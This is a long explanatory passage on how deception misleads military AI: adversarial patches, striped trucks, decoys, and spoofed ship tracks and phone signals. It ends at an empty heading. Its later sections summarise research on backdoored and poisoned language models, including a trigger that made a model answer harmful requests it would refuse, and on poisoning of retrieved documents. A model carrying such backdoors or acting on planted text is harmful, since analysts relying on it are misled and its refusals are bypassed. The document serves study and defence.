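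Later work on performative prediction extends the idea to any model whose use changes the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which leads drivers to fill it. An engineer might aim for a model that is performatively stable or one that is performatively optimal. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data changes nothing. An optimal model makes the smallest errors once everyone has reacted to it. A stable model may be far from optimal, and this will not show in the data that its use produces.

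Repeated retraining reliably settles on a stable model only if people react mildly enough to each change in the model. In the town it might never settle. The army follows up on vans, so the group stages them. The retrained model then gives vans almost no weight, and the group stops because nobody is reacting. Vans become informative again, and the next model gives them more weight. The group's costs can also change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models costs of faking that depend on the classifier's earlier decisions. For example, a group that has run empty vans for a month already has the drivers and the routes, so a second month takes less effort.

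The army might do better by committing to a policy on how often it follows up on sightings. Suppose that staging vans at a building takes the group 1 unit of effort, and that it gains 4 units from each drone flight the army wastes there. Staging is then worthwhile only if the army follows up on more than one sighting in four. If the army follows up on one in five, chosen at random, the group has no reason to stage anything, and 67% of the flights find a store. If the army follows up on every sighting and the group stages at 30%, only 35% of the flights find one.

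The restrained policy needs about half as many flights per store found as following every sighting does, but it finds only about three of the 20 stores instead of 16, so it suits an army that is short of drones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of gain steering, because it comes from changing the data and not from learning to read them better. Here steering works only if the group finds out about the policy and believes it.

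### Expensive signals and published rules

Vans are a weak indicator in this example because they are easy to fake. Suppose round-the-clock guards appear at the same rates as vans, at 80% of stores and 10% of other buildings. Two vans could visit 24 buildings in a night, but guarding a building takes four fighters working in shifts, so staging guards at 24 buildings would take 96. If the group can spare only eight fighters, it can stage guards at two buildings, and a guarded building still has a 62% chance of being a store.

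Hiding indicators can also make a store less useful, because some of them are part of what it does. A store that stops all deliveries isn't much use to the fighters it supplies. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes the link to malware gets past the filter but achieves nothing.

The economist Michael Spence's 1973 signalling theory generalises the idea. A signal separates two groups if it is sufficiently easier to send for the group that really has the quality. Whether it does also depends on what each group gains by sending it. A group that expects a bombed hospital to turn world opinion may be willing to post 96 fighters at empty buildings, so an indicator that is safe to rely on when only drone time is at stake may not be safe when a strike is at stake.

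Engineers can measure how hard each feature is to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded their phone use. They first paid people to change particular habits. People found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and average call length easier than the variation in call length. The researchers then offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whom the app classified as, say, a high earner. Telling people the rule reduced the performance of standard models by 23% on average. A model that accounted for how hard each habit is to fake lost about 8%.

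Colombia's government gave families a poverty score from 0 to 100 and offered subsidised health insurance to urban families scoring 47 or below. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records covering about 18 million people. After local officials learned the scoring formula, sometime after July 1997, a sharp jump appeared in the number of families at exactly the cutoff. Surveys in which nobody had anything to gain showed no such jump. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits their explanation that some politicians were trading eligibility for votes. If so, some of the people tampering with the data were also running the system.

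Keeping a decision rule secret may not prevent manipulation, because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. Secrecy can also lead to more errors. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues consider a bank whose applicants must guess its secret rule from what happened to their friends. The bank can then no longer predict how applicants will react. Those who try to change just enough to qualify end up near the boundary, where a small mistake in the guess leaves them on the wrong side. The paper shows that a secret rule can therefore produce more errors than the same rule made public, even when applicants' guesses are quite good. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) likewise finds that hiding a classifier from people who learn from past classifiers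 raises the guaranteed upper limit on its mistakes.

Those results suit banks better than armies. A bank and a solvent applicant both want the loan to go through. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) attributes the value of openness to this partial overlap of interests, and notes that a classifier's owner facing a full adversary gains more by hiding its random choices. An armed group is close to a full adversary, so an army has good reason not to announce how it weighs vans. But the army shares an interest with the town's doctors, who would like to know what will convince it that their building is a clinic. If the army told them, the group would hear about it too, so the army should ask for evidence that a weapons store would find hard to imitate, such as regular visits by an outside medical organisation.

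### What if nobody knows the staging rate?

The calculations above use a staging rate of 30%, but a real army wouldn't know the figure. Zlotnick reports a similar complaint from critics inside the CIA, who said analysts would never agree on exact likelihood ratios. Supporters replied that analysts disagree just as much when they write "probably", but the disagreement is harder to see. That is a fair defence of using numbers, but it doesn't help anyone find the right number.

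The army can instead calculate the staging rate at which its decision would change. Suppose it sends a drone to watch any building that has at least a 50% chance of being a store. Vans visit 16 stores and, for ordinary reasons, eight other buildings. The probability that a visited building is a store falls below 50% once vans visit more than 16 other buildings. This happens when the group stages visits to more than 11% of the 80 other buildings, or about nine. The analysts then only have to judge whether the group is staging visits to more or fewer than nine buildings, and they may have useful information, such as how many vans the group owns.

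The 99% probability from the three indicators depends on the army being nearly certain that the group has staged almost nothing. Suppose the army considers a strike only above 80%. If one officer stages all three indicators together, a staging rate of 3%, or three buildings, is enough to lower the probability to 77%, and the army would no longer consider a strike.

Sometimes the army can estimate the rate of staging from how common an indicator is. Without staging, drones should see vans at about 24 of the 100 buildings, and at the 11% flip point they should see them at about 32. Chance would usually move the count by only three or four, so the army would probably notice. Camacho and Conover found manipulation in a similar way, from the number of families at the cutoff. But about ten buildings should show all three indicators without staging and 13 at the flip point, a difference that could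 easily be due to chance. A higher count could also mean that the group has opened more stores.

The flip point also depends on the group's other choices. If the group hides the vans at half of its stores, a sighting means only a 50% chance that the building is a store, even with no staging. If the group knows the army's threshold, it may stage just under 11% of the other buildings, so that the army keeps sending drones to every sighting and wastes nearly half of them. Against a skilled opponent, the flip point may therefore be a reasonable guess at the actual staging rate.

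For a strike, the army can raise the flip point by finding an indicator that the group can't stage. If the group can arrange the vans and the phone call but doesn't know about the informant, the flip point rises from 3% to 31%. The group would then have to stage about 25 buildings instead of three to change the decision, which the army would be much more likely to notice.

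## How do camouflage and decoys mislead machine sensing?

An army relies on software to spot vans, guards and launchers before it assesses them. Detectors, which are classifiers that also locate objects in an image, do much of this work. For each region of the image, a typical detector gives an objectness score, which estimates how likely the region is to contain any object, and then a label such as "truck".

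Suppose the armed group near the market drapes a patterned sheet over its rocket launcher. If the detector finds nothing, that is a miss. If it finds an object but calls it a bus, that is a wrong label. If the group inflates a rubber launcher in a field and the detector calls it a launcher, the label fits the object's appearance, but the object is a dummy.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. Analysts review what the software flags, so they see wrong labels and dummies but not the objects it misses. An analyst who looks at the picture will often correct a wrong label, but may still be fooled by a good dummy.

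### Why image models fail

A model learns whatever separates its training examples, including things people ignore. If nearly every military truck in the training pictures is dark green, the model can rely on green paint as much as on the shape of the cab. It then does badly on trucks that look unlike its examples, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, reports such a failure in a model trained on satellite pictures of towns, which often labelled a Jeep in the desert as a building.

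An opponent can also design a pattern against a particular model. Take a very simple model that multiplies each of 100,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. One picture of a truck scores 3. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and someone changes every pixel by 0.01, which is hardly visible. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. If an opponent who knows the weights picks the direction of each change, they all add up:

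100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

The total falls from 3 to −7, so the model no longer reports a truck. Real models are not simple sums, but they often behave roughly like one when the changes are small.

An opponent who hasn't broken into the drone can't edit the pixels in its images, so physical attacks place a visible pattern, called an adversarial patch, on part of the object or near it. The patch must still work after printing, at a distance, in changing light and from odd camera angles. Researchers have also patterned whole objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a model labelled as a rifle.

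Keeping a model secret may not protect it much. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that sorted tiny pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy. An attacker with a full copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, where random guessing would score 10%. An attacker without a copy, who had to collect different training data and guessed the model's design wrongly, still cut it to 18% by building a stand-in model and developing the attack on that. Both attackers could alter every pixel, so the test is better evidence for the usefulness of a stand-in than for the effect of painted camouflage.

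The same team tried two defences on this model. The first split the training data among three models so that two could stay in reserve. This made each model weaker, and accuracy under the stand-in attack fell to between 10% and 12%. The second scrambled the pixels in a secret way, which made attacks much less effective, but the model lost about 20% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### RAND's field test

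The RAND team mainly asked whether anyone could use such attacks in a war. They imagined an American force using cameras, radar and intercepted speech to search for a valuable enemy vehicle, while the enemy tried to keep it from being detected. They left decoys for later work.

For the camera test, the researchers attached printed patches to a Jeep and drove it around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three models. Patches added digitally to images cut detection almost to zero. The printed patches could make a model detect two objects instead of one Jeep, but this stopped above about 100 feet (30 m), where the camera could no longer capture the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against a distant aircraft.

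They add that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to track the vehicle. But neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so a patch that works from one angle will probably keep working until the drone or the truck has moved, and the failures could be much further apart.

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image, and it works at night. A corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar back towards its source, appears in the image as a bright spot. In a simulated test, placing a one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered a model's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56.

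That recovery is close to a best case for the defender, because the attacker did not respond to it. A fairer test would let the attacker change the number, size and position of the reflectors after each retraining, and would measure the score after several rounds. The researchers expected that larger reflectors could hide a whole scene, but didn't test them. However, a patch of radar glare would also invite a closer look.

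For intercepted speech, researchers compared a designed attack with crude ones. A model that recognised Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time. Designed static, too faint for a listener to notice, cut this to 70%. Ordinary static cut it to 56%, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. The comparison favours the crude methods a little, since the designed static was made to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. But the designed static stopped working when the researchers played it aloud and sent it by radio.

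RAND's "Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence" concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because ordinary methods of hiding them are often cheaper and work better. The RAND team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

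### Newer experiments

The RAND study dates from around 2022, and later physical tests look somewhat better for the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patches on and around real cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres up, heights at which RAND's patches had no effect. In digital tests, strips laid on the ground around the car worked best, lowering its objectness score by up to 86%. Outdoors, a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked best because the camera could see it more consistently, and it lowered the score by 66% to 80%.

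Whether that counts as a miss depends on the detector's threshold. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31 with the patch. A detector that reports everything above 0.5 would miss it, but lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch it and also report many more things that aren't cars. Woo and Lee had complete knowledge of the detector, an older one called YOLOv3, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to what an armed group could expect.

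Many other tests use toy cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale car with printed film and reported success rates of 66% to 73% against three groups of models. The rates were lower than in simulation because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones. A toy car one metre from a camera takes up as much of the picture as a real car 18 metres away, but the test leaves out mud and the haze that builds up over a longer distance.

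People easily notice a patch, so it is less useful where someone also watches the video. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to deceive both the software and the viewer. The team, which includes US Army researchers, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in the style of their surroundings while lowering a detector's score. A standard measure of detection accuracy fell by more than 38%. In a small physical test, with a 3D-printed car in front of projected scenes, the attack succeeded every time.

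The radar evidence still comes entirely from simulation. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) found that four well-placed reflectors fooled one recognition model 69% of the time, even when the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. Earlier methods assumed the attacker knew it. Few people can read radar images, so an army may rely on software more for radar than for photographs, and a trick that deceives only software could be more useful against radar.

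Woo and Lee's result is consistent with RAND's football field. To work with the same camera at 25,000 feet, one of the distances RAND considered, a patch that works at 60 metres would have to be about 127 times as wide, or 150 metres. The patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, so a zoom lens could make the original patch effective again by sharpening the pattern along with the car. RAND was mostly concerned with aircraft watching from far away, but many of the drones that now hunt trucks in Ukraine fly close enough to resolve a roof-sized pattern easily.

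### Russia's striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks painted with bold white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both covering even the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was attacking supply trucks far behind the front with the Hornet, an American drone whose software can pick out targets for an operator to confirm.

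The zebra stripes on Russian military trucks resemble the dazzle paint on First World War ships but probably serve a different purpose. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy points out that Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage and markings, so models learn these along with the vehicles' shapes. According to Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the pictures the model trained on. Unlike a designed patch, the stripes require no knowledge of the Ukrainian model, which makes them more like the crude static in RAND's speech test.

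The pictures of Russia's striped trucks don't show that the paint works, and the experts who commented had no figures on whether striped trucks survive more often than plain ones. One of the Russian bloggers who spread the pictures doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. The paint does little against thermal cameras, which detect heat from the engine.

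The evidence is slightly better for an older Russian trick. In 2023, Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She gave no numbers, and she was talking about models in general, not the ones in Ukrainian weapons.

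People can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one, so Newdick thinks the paint is useful only where software searches without anyone watching. That may not be common yet, since UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly the drones remotely.

In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life". Ukrainian engineers would need to retrain their classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and then Russia could change the pattern. The engineers could shorten the cycle by adding many random patterns to simulated trucks, so the model learns to rely less on paint. Newdick says it is unclear how well this would work against an endless supply of new designs. He also suggests Ukraine could train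 drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that.

Retraining a model to recognise camouflage can, however, put protected targets at risk. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that a model trained too aggressively on a pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Suppose 50 striped military trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles use a road each day. Before retraining, a model flags 40% of the trucks and 0.5% of the civilian vehicles, or 20 trucks and 10 civilian vehicles. After retraining, it flags 90% of the trucks and 2% of the civilian vehicles, or 45 trucks and 40 civilian vehicles. The army finds more than twice as many trucks, but the civilian share of flagged vehicles rises from a third to almost half. An engineer who measured only the share of trucks found would miss that increase.

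### Russia's drone decoys

Russia also uses decoys in very large numbers. Since 2024, it has sent unarmed drones along with its armed Shahed and Geran attack drones, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). The decoys are made of foam or wood, and each carries a Luneburg lens, a device that returns a strong radar echo, so they look much like the armed drones on radar. Maurin writes that, according to media reports, half of the drones launched are decoys, though the headline of one report linked in the article gives a figure of about 40%.

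Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, which is a reason to be careful with the article's enthusiasm. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker did. Ukraine responded partly by building cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. If a decoy costs close to $10,000, Ukraine can send three Stings after it and still spend less than Russia. Better recognition would also help, but cheap interceptors reduce the money lost when a defender mistakes a decoy for a real target.

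That solution works in the sky, where shooting at a dummy mainly wastes an interceptor, but a strike on a dummy on the ground can kill people. Suppose the armed group has six real launchers and places forty rubber ones among houses, and that each strike has a 5% chance of killing a bystander. An army that could identify the real launchers would expect 0.3 deadly accidents from six strikes, while one that struck all 46 would expect 2.3.

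There is less evidence about how deception affects software than about how it affects costs. In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call to find out whether Russian soldiers held a trench near Pokrovsk. The Russians were listening, and within two minutes two of them came out to check, in view of a drone. The call deceived people, and Maurin says a similar effect on automated classifiers has been proposed but not observed. Maurin adds that software trained on confirmed examples would learn to recognise a known fake.

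### Comparing several sensors

Paint doesn't change a truck's radar echo, and a foam drone with a lens doesn't look like a Shahed to a good camera. An army can therefore compare sensors, but how much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose it watches the armed group's launchers with a camera, a thermal camera and a radar:

| Software reports a launcher if | Sensors the group must fool to hide a real launcher | Sensors the group must fool to pass off a dummy |
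|---|---|---|
| any one sensor detects it | 3 | 1 |
| at least two detect it | 2 | 2 |
| all three detect it | 1 | 3 |

A rule that makes it harder to hide launchers also makes it easier to pass off dummies as real. The army could use the first rule to decide where to send a drone and the last to decide whether a strike is worth considering. Similarly, in RAND's imagined force, a detection by any sensor could start the process, but a person had to confirm the target. If the army used a single rule for both decisions, the group would have an easy way either to hide its launchers or to pass off its dummies.

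Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to recognise her, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. The software changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded its record of her movement each time. The researchers recommend that software keep following an object when its label changes. They make a good case for combining sensors this way, but they didn't measure how well the method resists an opponent who knows about it.

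### Does more sensing end deception?

Drones, satellites and radio receivers now watch battlefields so closely that hiding seems to be getting much harder. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that American soldiers should assume they are always under observation. It concludes that units should manage what the enemy sees, because hiding alone no longer protects them. This suggests that deception will continue even when software can search all the data these sensors collect.

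*Military Deception*, a RAND commentary by Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal (2019), argues that AI could help people who hide and fake at least as much as it helps people who search. It opens with the film *WarGames*, in which a computer fills the screens of an American command centre with Soviet missiles that don't exist. Both sides do seem to have access to the same kinds of tools. New America, a Washington think tank, lists 3D printing, drones, AI and commercial sensing among the technologies that are changing military deception.

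Both sides of the dispute have evidence, but about different things. RAND's doubts are about hiding, which does get harder when an army has several kinds of sensor and can retrain its models. Geist and Blumenthal's case is strongest for faking, which RAND left out. A perfect detector would correctly find 46 objects that look like launchers in the armed group's fields. Sharper cameras would find the dummies as reliably as the real launchers, so the army would still have to work out which six can fire.

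How well decoys work depends largely on whether an army can check a suspected launcher more cheaply and quickly than the opposing group can fake one. A small drone that flies up close may see signs of a decoy, such as no tyre marks behind the launcher or an engine that never warms up. Suppose the army has 46 suspected launchers to check and can inspect ten a night. It needs five nights to inspect them all, so it will never finish if the group moves everything around every third night.

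## How do altered records and poisoned data steer a system's judgments?

A decoy such as a rubber launcher has to stand in a field, where someone may walk up and discover that it is fake. An armed group that can change what an army's software reads may not need a physical decoy. It could poison a model's training data, plant a document that a language model will look up when an analyst asks about a building, or falsify a live record or signal, such as an entry in a town's health register or a ship's reported position.

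Some writers use one name for several of these. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts planted documents as data poisoning along with corrupted training examples. But they differ in what the opponent must control and in how the army could repair the damage:

| Point of entry | What the opponent must control | How long the effect lasts | What could expose it |
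|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples, before training | Until engineers retrain or replace the model | Strange behaviour in rare cases; ordinary tests may show nothing |
| Retrieved documents | A document in the collection that the model searches | Until someone removes the document | The document itself, if the answer cites it |
| Live records and signals | A transmitter, a database or the person who keeps it | As long as the false signal or entry continues | Disagreement with another sensor or an older copy |

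An analyst who finds a planted document can delete it, and the system won't use it in its next answer. But a training example can't be deleted from a finished model in the same way, because the model doesn't store its examples as separate records. During training, each example slightly changed many of the model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights.

### Training data

Suppose someone slips pictures of trucks with a yellow triangle on the door into an army's training data and labels them "bus". The model learns that a yellow triangle means a bus. It still recognises other trucks because the data includes thousands of correctly labelled examples. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the triangle is its trigger. Engineers who test the model on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong, since none of the trucks in them has a triangle. Hershkovitz calls such an attack dormant, because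 the opponent can plant it in peacetime and use it only in a crisis.

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) is 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, whatever share of the training data they make up.

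Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' data.

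Gibberish is a harmless test behaviour that the researchers chose because they could measure it during training. They also tried more useful backdoors. A trigger made one model switch from English to German. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned during fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Phrases that looked similar to the triggers rarely set off the behaviour.

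The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a model in actual use. Companies train their models much more before release, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive that training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model was small by current standards. Making a model misjudge a building in a particular town may also take more examples than making it write gibberish. The researchers put the documents straight into the data, while a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

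Another reason to be careful with the number is that a made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data, so the model learns nothing different about it from clean documents. By contrast, the data contain many true claims that contradict a false one about vaccines. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this harder kind of attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, about 2,000 articles that a language model wrote for $5. Without a trigger, the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than a clean one.

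That effect is modest compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, and it took eight times as many documents. But the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose its model by those scores would have had no warning of the poisoning. If competition from true documents limits this kind of attack, obscure facts are more exposed than well-known ones. A false claim about the clinic by the market would compete with perhaps two pages, rather than the thousands that discuss vaccines.

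An attacker also needs a way to get poisoned data into a system. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in the copies that developers use for training. Volunteers may reverse a false edit within minutes, but a developer who copies the site during those minutes keeps the false version. An attacker could also poison a model that others build on. As *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes, clinical researchers often start from models that others have already trained, so one poisoned model could affect many later ones.

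An army that collects all its own pictures can still have its training data poisoned. If its drones film the group's rubber launchers and an analyst labels them as real, the next model will train on false examples, even though the group never had access to the army's computers.

### Documents that a model looks up

Many language-model tools search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software compares the analyst's question with every passage in the collection, picks the few closest matches, perhaps five, and gives them to the model along with the question. To succeed, a planted passage must rank among those few and then influence the model's answer.

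PoisonedRAG drew early attention to this problem. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five malicious texts per question to collections of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The system retrieved five passages for each question, so the planted texts could make up everything it retrieved. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reported higher success rates than earlier attacks while planting only one text per question.

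A large number of true documents protects a system less during retrieval than during training. The model learns from all of them in training, but retrieval uses only the best matches, so a passage that an attacker wrote to fit a particular question can outrank 200 true ones. The attacker does have to guess what the analyst will ask, but that is fairly easy for the building by the market, since the army will certainly ask what it is.

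Experiments in which the attacker chooses both the question and the false answer are close to the best case for the attacker. The most discussed example from the open internet is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Hershkovitz describes how its material got into some language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training and search tools may find it. In early 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false stories the network had spread, and about a third of their answers repeated the stories.

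Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. Most of those references came up on narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered. The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap, and both tested chatbots that companies have since replaced. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly missing information, not a successful campaign against the models. An army would face the problem either way, because its questions about particular buildings in a besieged town are also very narrow.

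One defence is to let the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, as Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). If one of five passages is false, the other four outvote it, and for some answers the researchers can prove that a limited number of planted passages won't change the result. But if the army's collection holds only two genuine documents about the building, the group needs only three false ones to win the vote. The method also treats the passages as independent, but one clerk may have written several of them.

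### Ships that broadcast their own position

Civilians have long falsified records at sea. International rules require most large ships to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a moving ship's nine-digit identity number, position, speed and course every few seconds. The position usually comes from a satellite navigation receiver such as GPS. Every few minutes the transmitter also sends the ship's name, type, size and destination, most of which the crew types in. Other ships use the messages to avoid collisions, and shore stations and satellites collect them for coastguards, traders and armed forces.

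The standard ship-tracking message contains nothing that proves who sent it, so false tracks can arise in several ways. A crew can make its own transmitter report a false position or use another ship's identity. Someone ashore can broadcast messages for a ship that isn't there, or feed invented messages to a website that gathers reports from volunteers. A ship with an honest crew can also report a false position if someone transmits false satellite navigation signals and its receiver uses them, so a false track doesn't prove that the crew is hiding anything.

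In June 2021 false AIS ship-tracking data showed two NATO warships, Britain's HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen, leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, where Russia has a naval base. Webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at the quay, as the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News. Five days later Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Software that had kept the false track would have recorded this as a second approach in a week, which would look like a pattern.

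Simple arithmetic can expose some false tracks. If a tanker's reported positions are 90 nautical miles apart after one hour, it would have had to travel at 90 knots, which is impossible for a tanker. An identity number that appears in two oceans on the same day also needs an explanation. If a forger avoids both mistakes, the army needs evidence from a source other than the ship's own messages.

Satellite images are one way to check a ship's reported track. If the track puts a 250-metre tanker at a certain point at 10:14 and a radar image from 10:14 shows empty sea, the track is false. A match proves less, because an image of a ship of the right length in the right place doesn't reveal its name, and a similar tanker could be using the first tanker's identity. A satellite may also pass only every few days, which gives a forger time to falsify the track between passes.

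Radio direction finding locates the transmitter. Suppose a ship claims to be 60 km from one receiver and 30 km from another. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so its signal should reach the first receiver 100 microseconds after the second. If it arrives 40 microseconds before the second, the transmitter is somewhere else. Two receivers narrow its position to a curve, and more receivers narrow it to a point. This works against a station ashore that invents ships and against a crew that reports a false position. If someone fed the message to a website without transmitting it, no other receiver will have heard it, which is also a clue. But direction finding can't expose a boat that reports its true position under another ship's name.

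A crew can also switch the transmitter off. Software could treat a missing signal as suspicious, but it is very weak evidence that a fishing boat is smuggling. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) compared radar images with AIS data and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking. Many have ordinary reasons, including local rules that don't require a transmitter.

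### Phones with invented owners

The Pentagon now wants to falsify signals on land. Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026) describes a request to small companies, open from 23 September to 21 October 2026, for a device that produces the phone signals of people who don't exist. Phones reveal their location and identity even when nobody is talking, and an opponent can use this data to follow soldiers' routines, spot an important visitor, or find a secret base from the number of phones there.

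Each device should imitate at least two invented people, and later four or more. It should weigh less than two pounds (0.9 kg) and run for up to 36 hours. The signals must follow believable daily routines so that pattern-detection software doesn't flag them. At first they need only defeat basic analysis of phone traffic, but the Pentagon wants them to eventually defeat advanced AI that tracks behaviour.

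Suppose 60 soldiers leave a base at night and turn off their phones. Software that counts phones would record a drop from 60 to zero, which is a fairly good sign that something is about to happen. Thirty devices that each simulate the phones of two invented people would keep the count at 60, so the opponent would see an ordinary night. Fifteen devices simulating four people each would do the same, and together they would weigh less than 30 pounds. Japan used a similar trick in 1941, when it sent false radio traffic to make American analysts think its fleet was at home while the fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor. AI would add a daily routine for each phone, including the walk to breakfast.

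So far this is a design request, and there is no evidence that such phones fool anyone. Maurin's fake radio call worked, but only once and on human listeners. Imitating 60 people for a month is much harder, and a drone that saw no lights, cars or warm bodies at the base would expose the phones as fake.

The phones could also endanger civilians, since a few of them in a block of flats could make it look like a barracks. Phones that imitate civilians cause a slower problem. Once an opponent knows about them, a phone that goes to school in the morning and to a shop in the afternoon is weaker evidence that its owner is a civilian. The invented owners could also have social media accounts. The Intercept (2024) reported that American special operations forces wanted deepfake selfie videos of invented internet users, with matching false backgrounds, that social media companies' software would not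 detect.

An adversary can also alter a database without sending any false signal. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, sees protecting the military's own databases as a central problem, because hostile AI agents may one day get inside and alter entries unnoticed. InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026) ("The US military no longer knows what to believe"), a Ukrainian summary of a report in the magazine Defense One, adds that people have already played AI pranks on Bradley's headquarters. The warning about agents is a forecast, but it describes the hardest case for a decision support system. A false ship track conflicts with what is actually at sea, but the software may have no data that contradicts an altered entry in the army's own list of clinics.

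### Corrupting an opponent's data as a strategy

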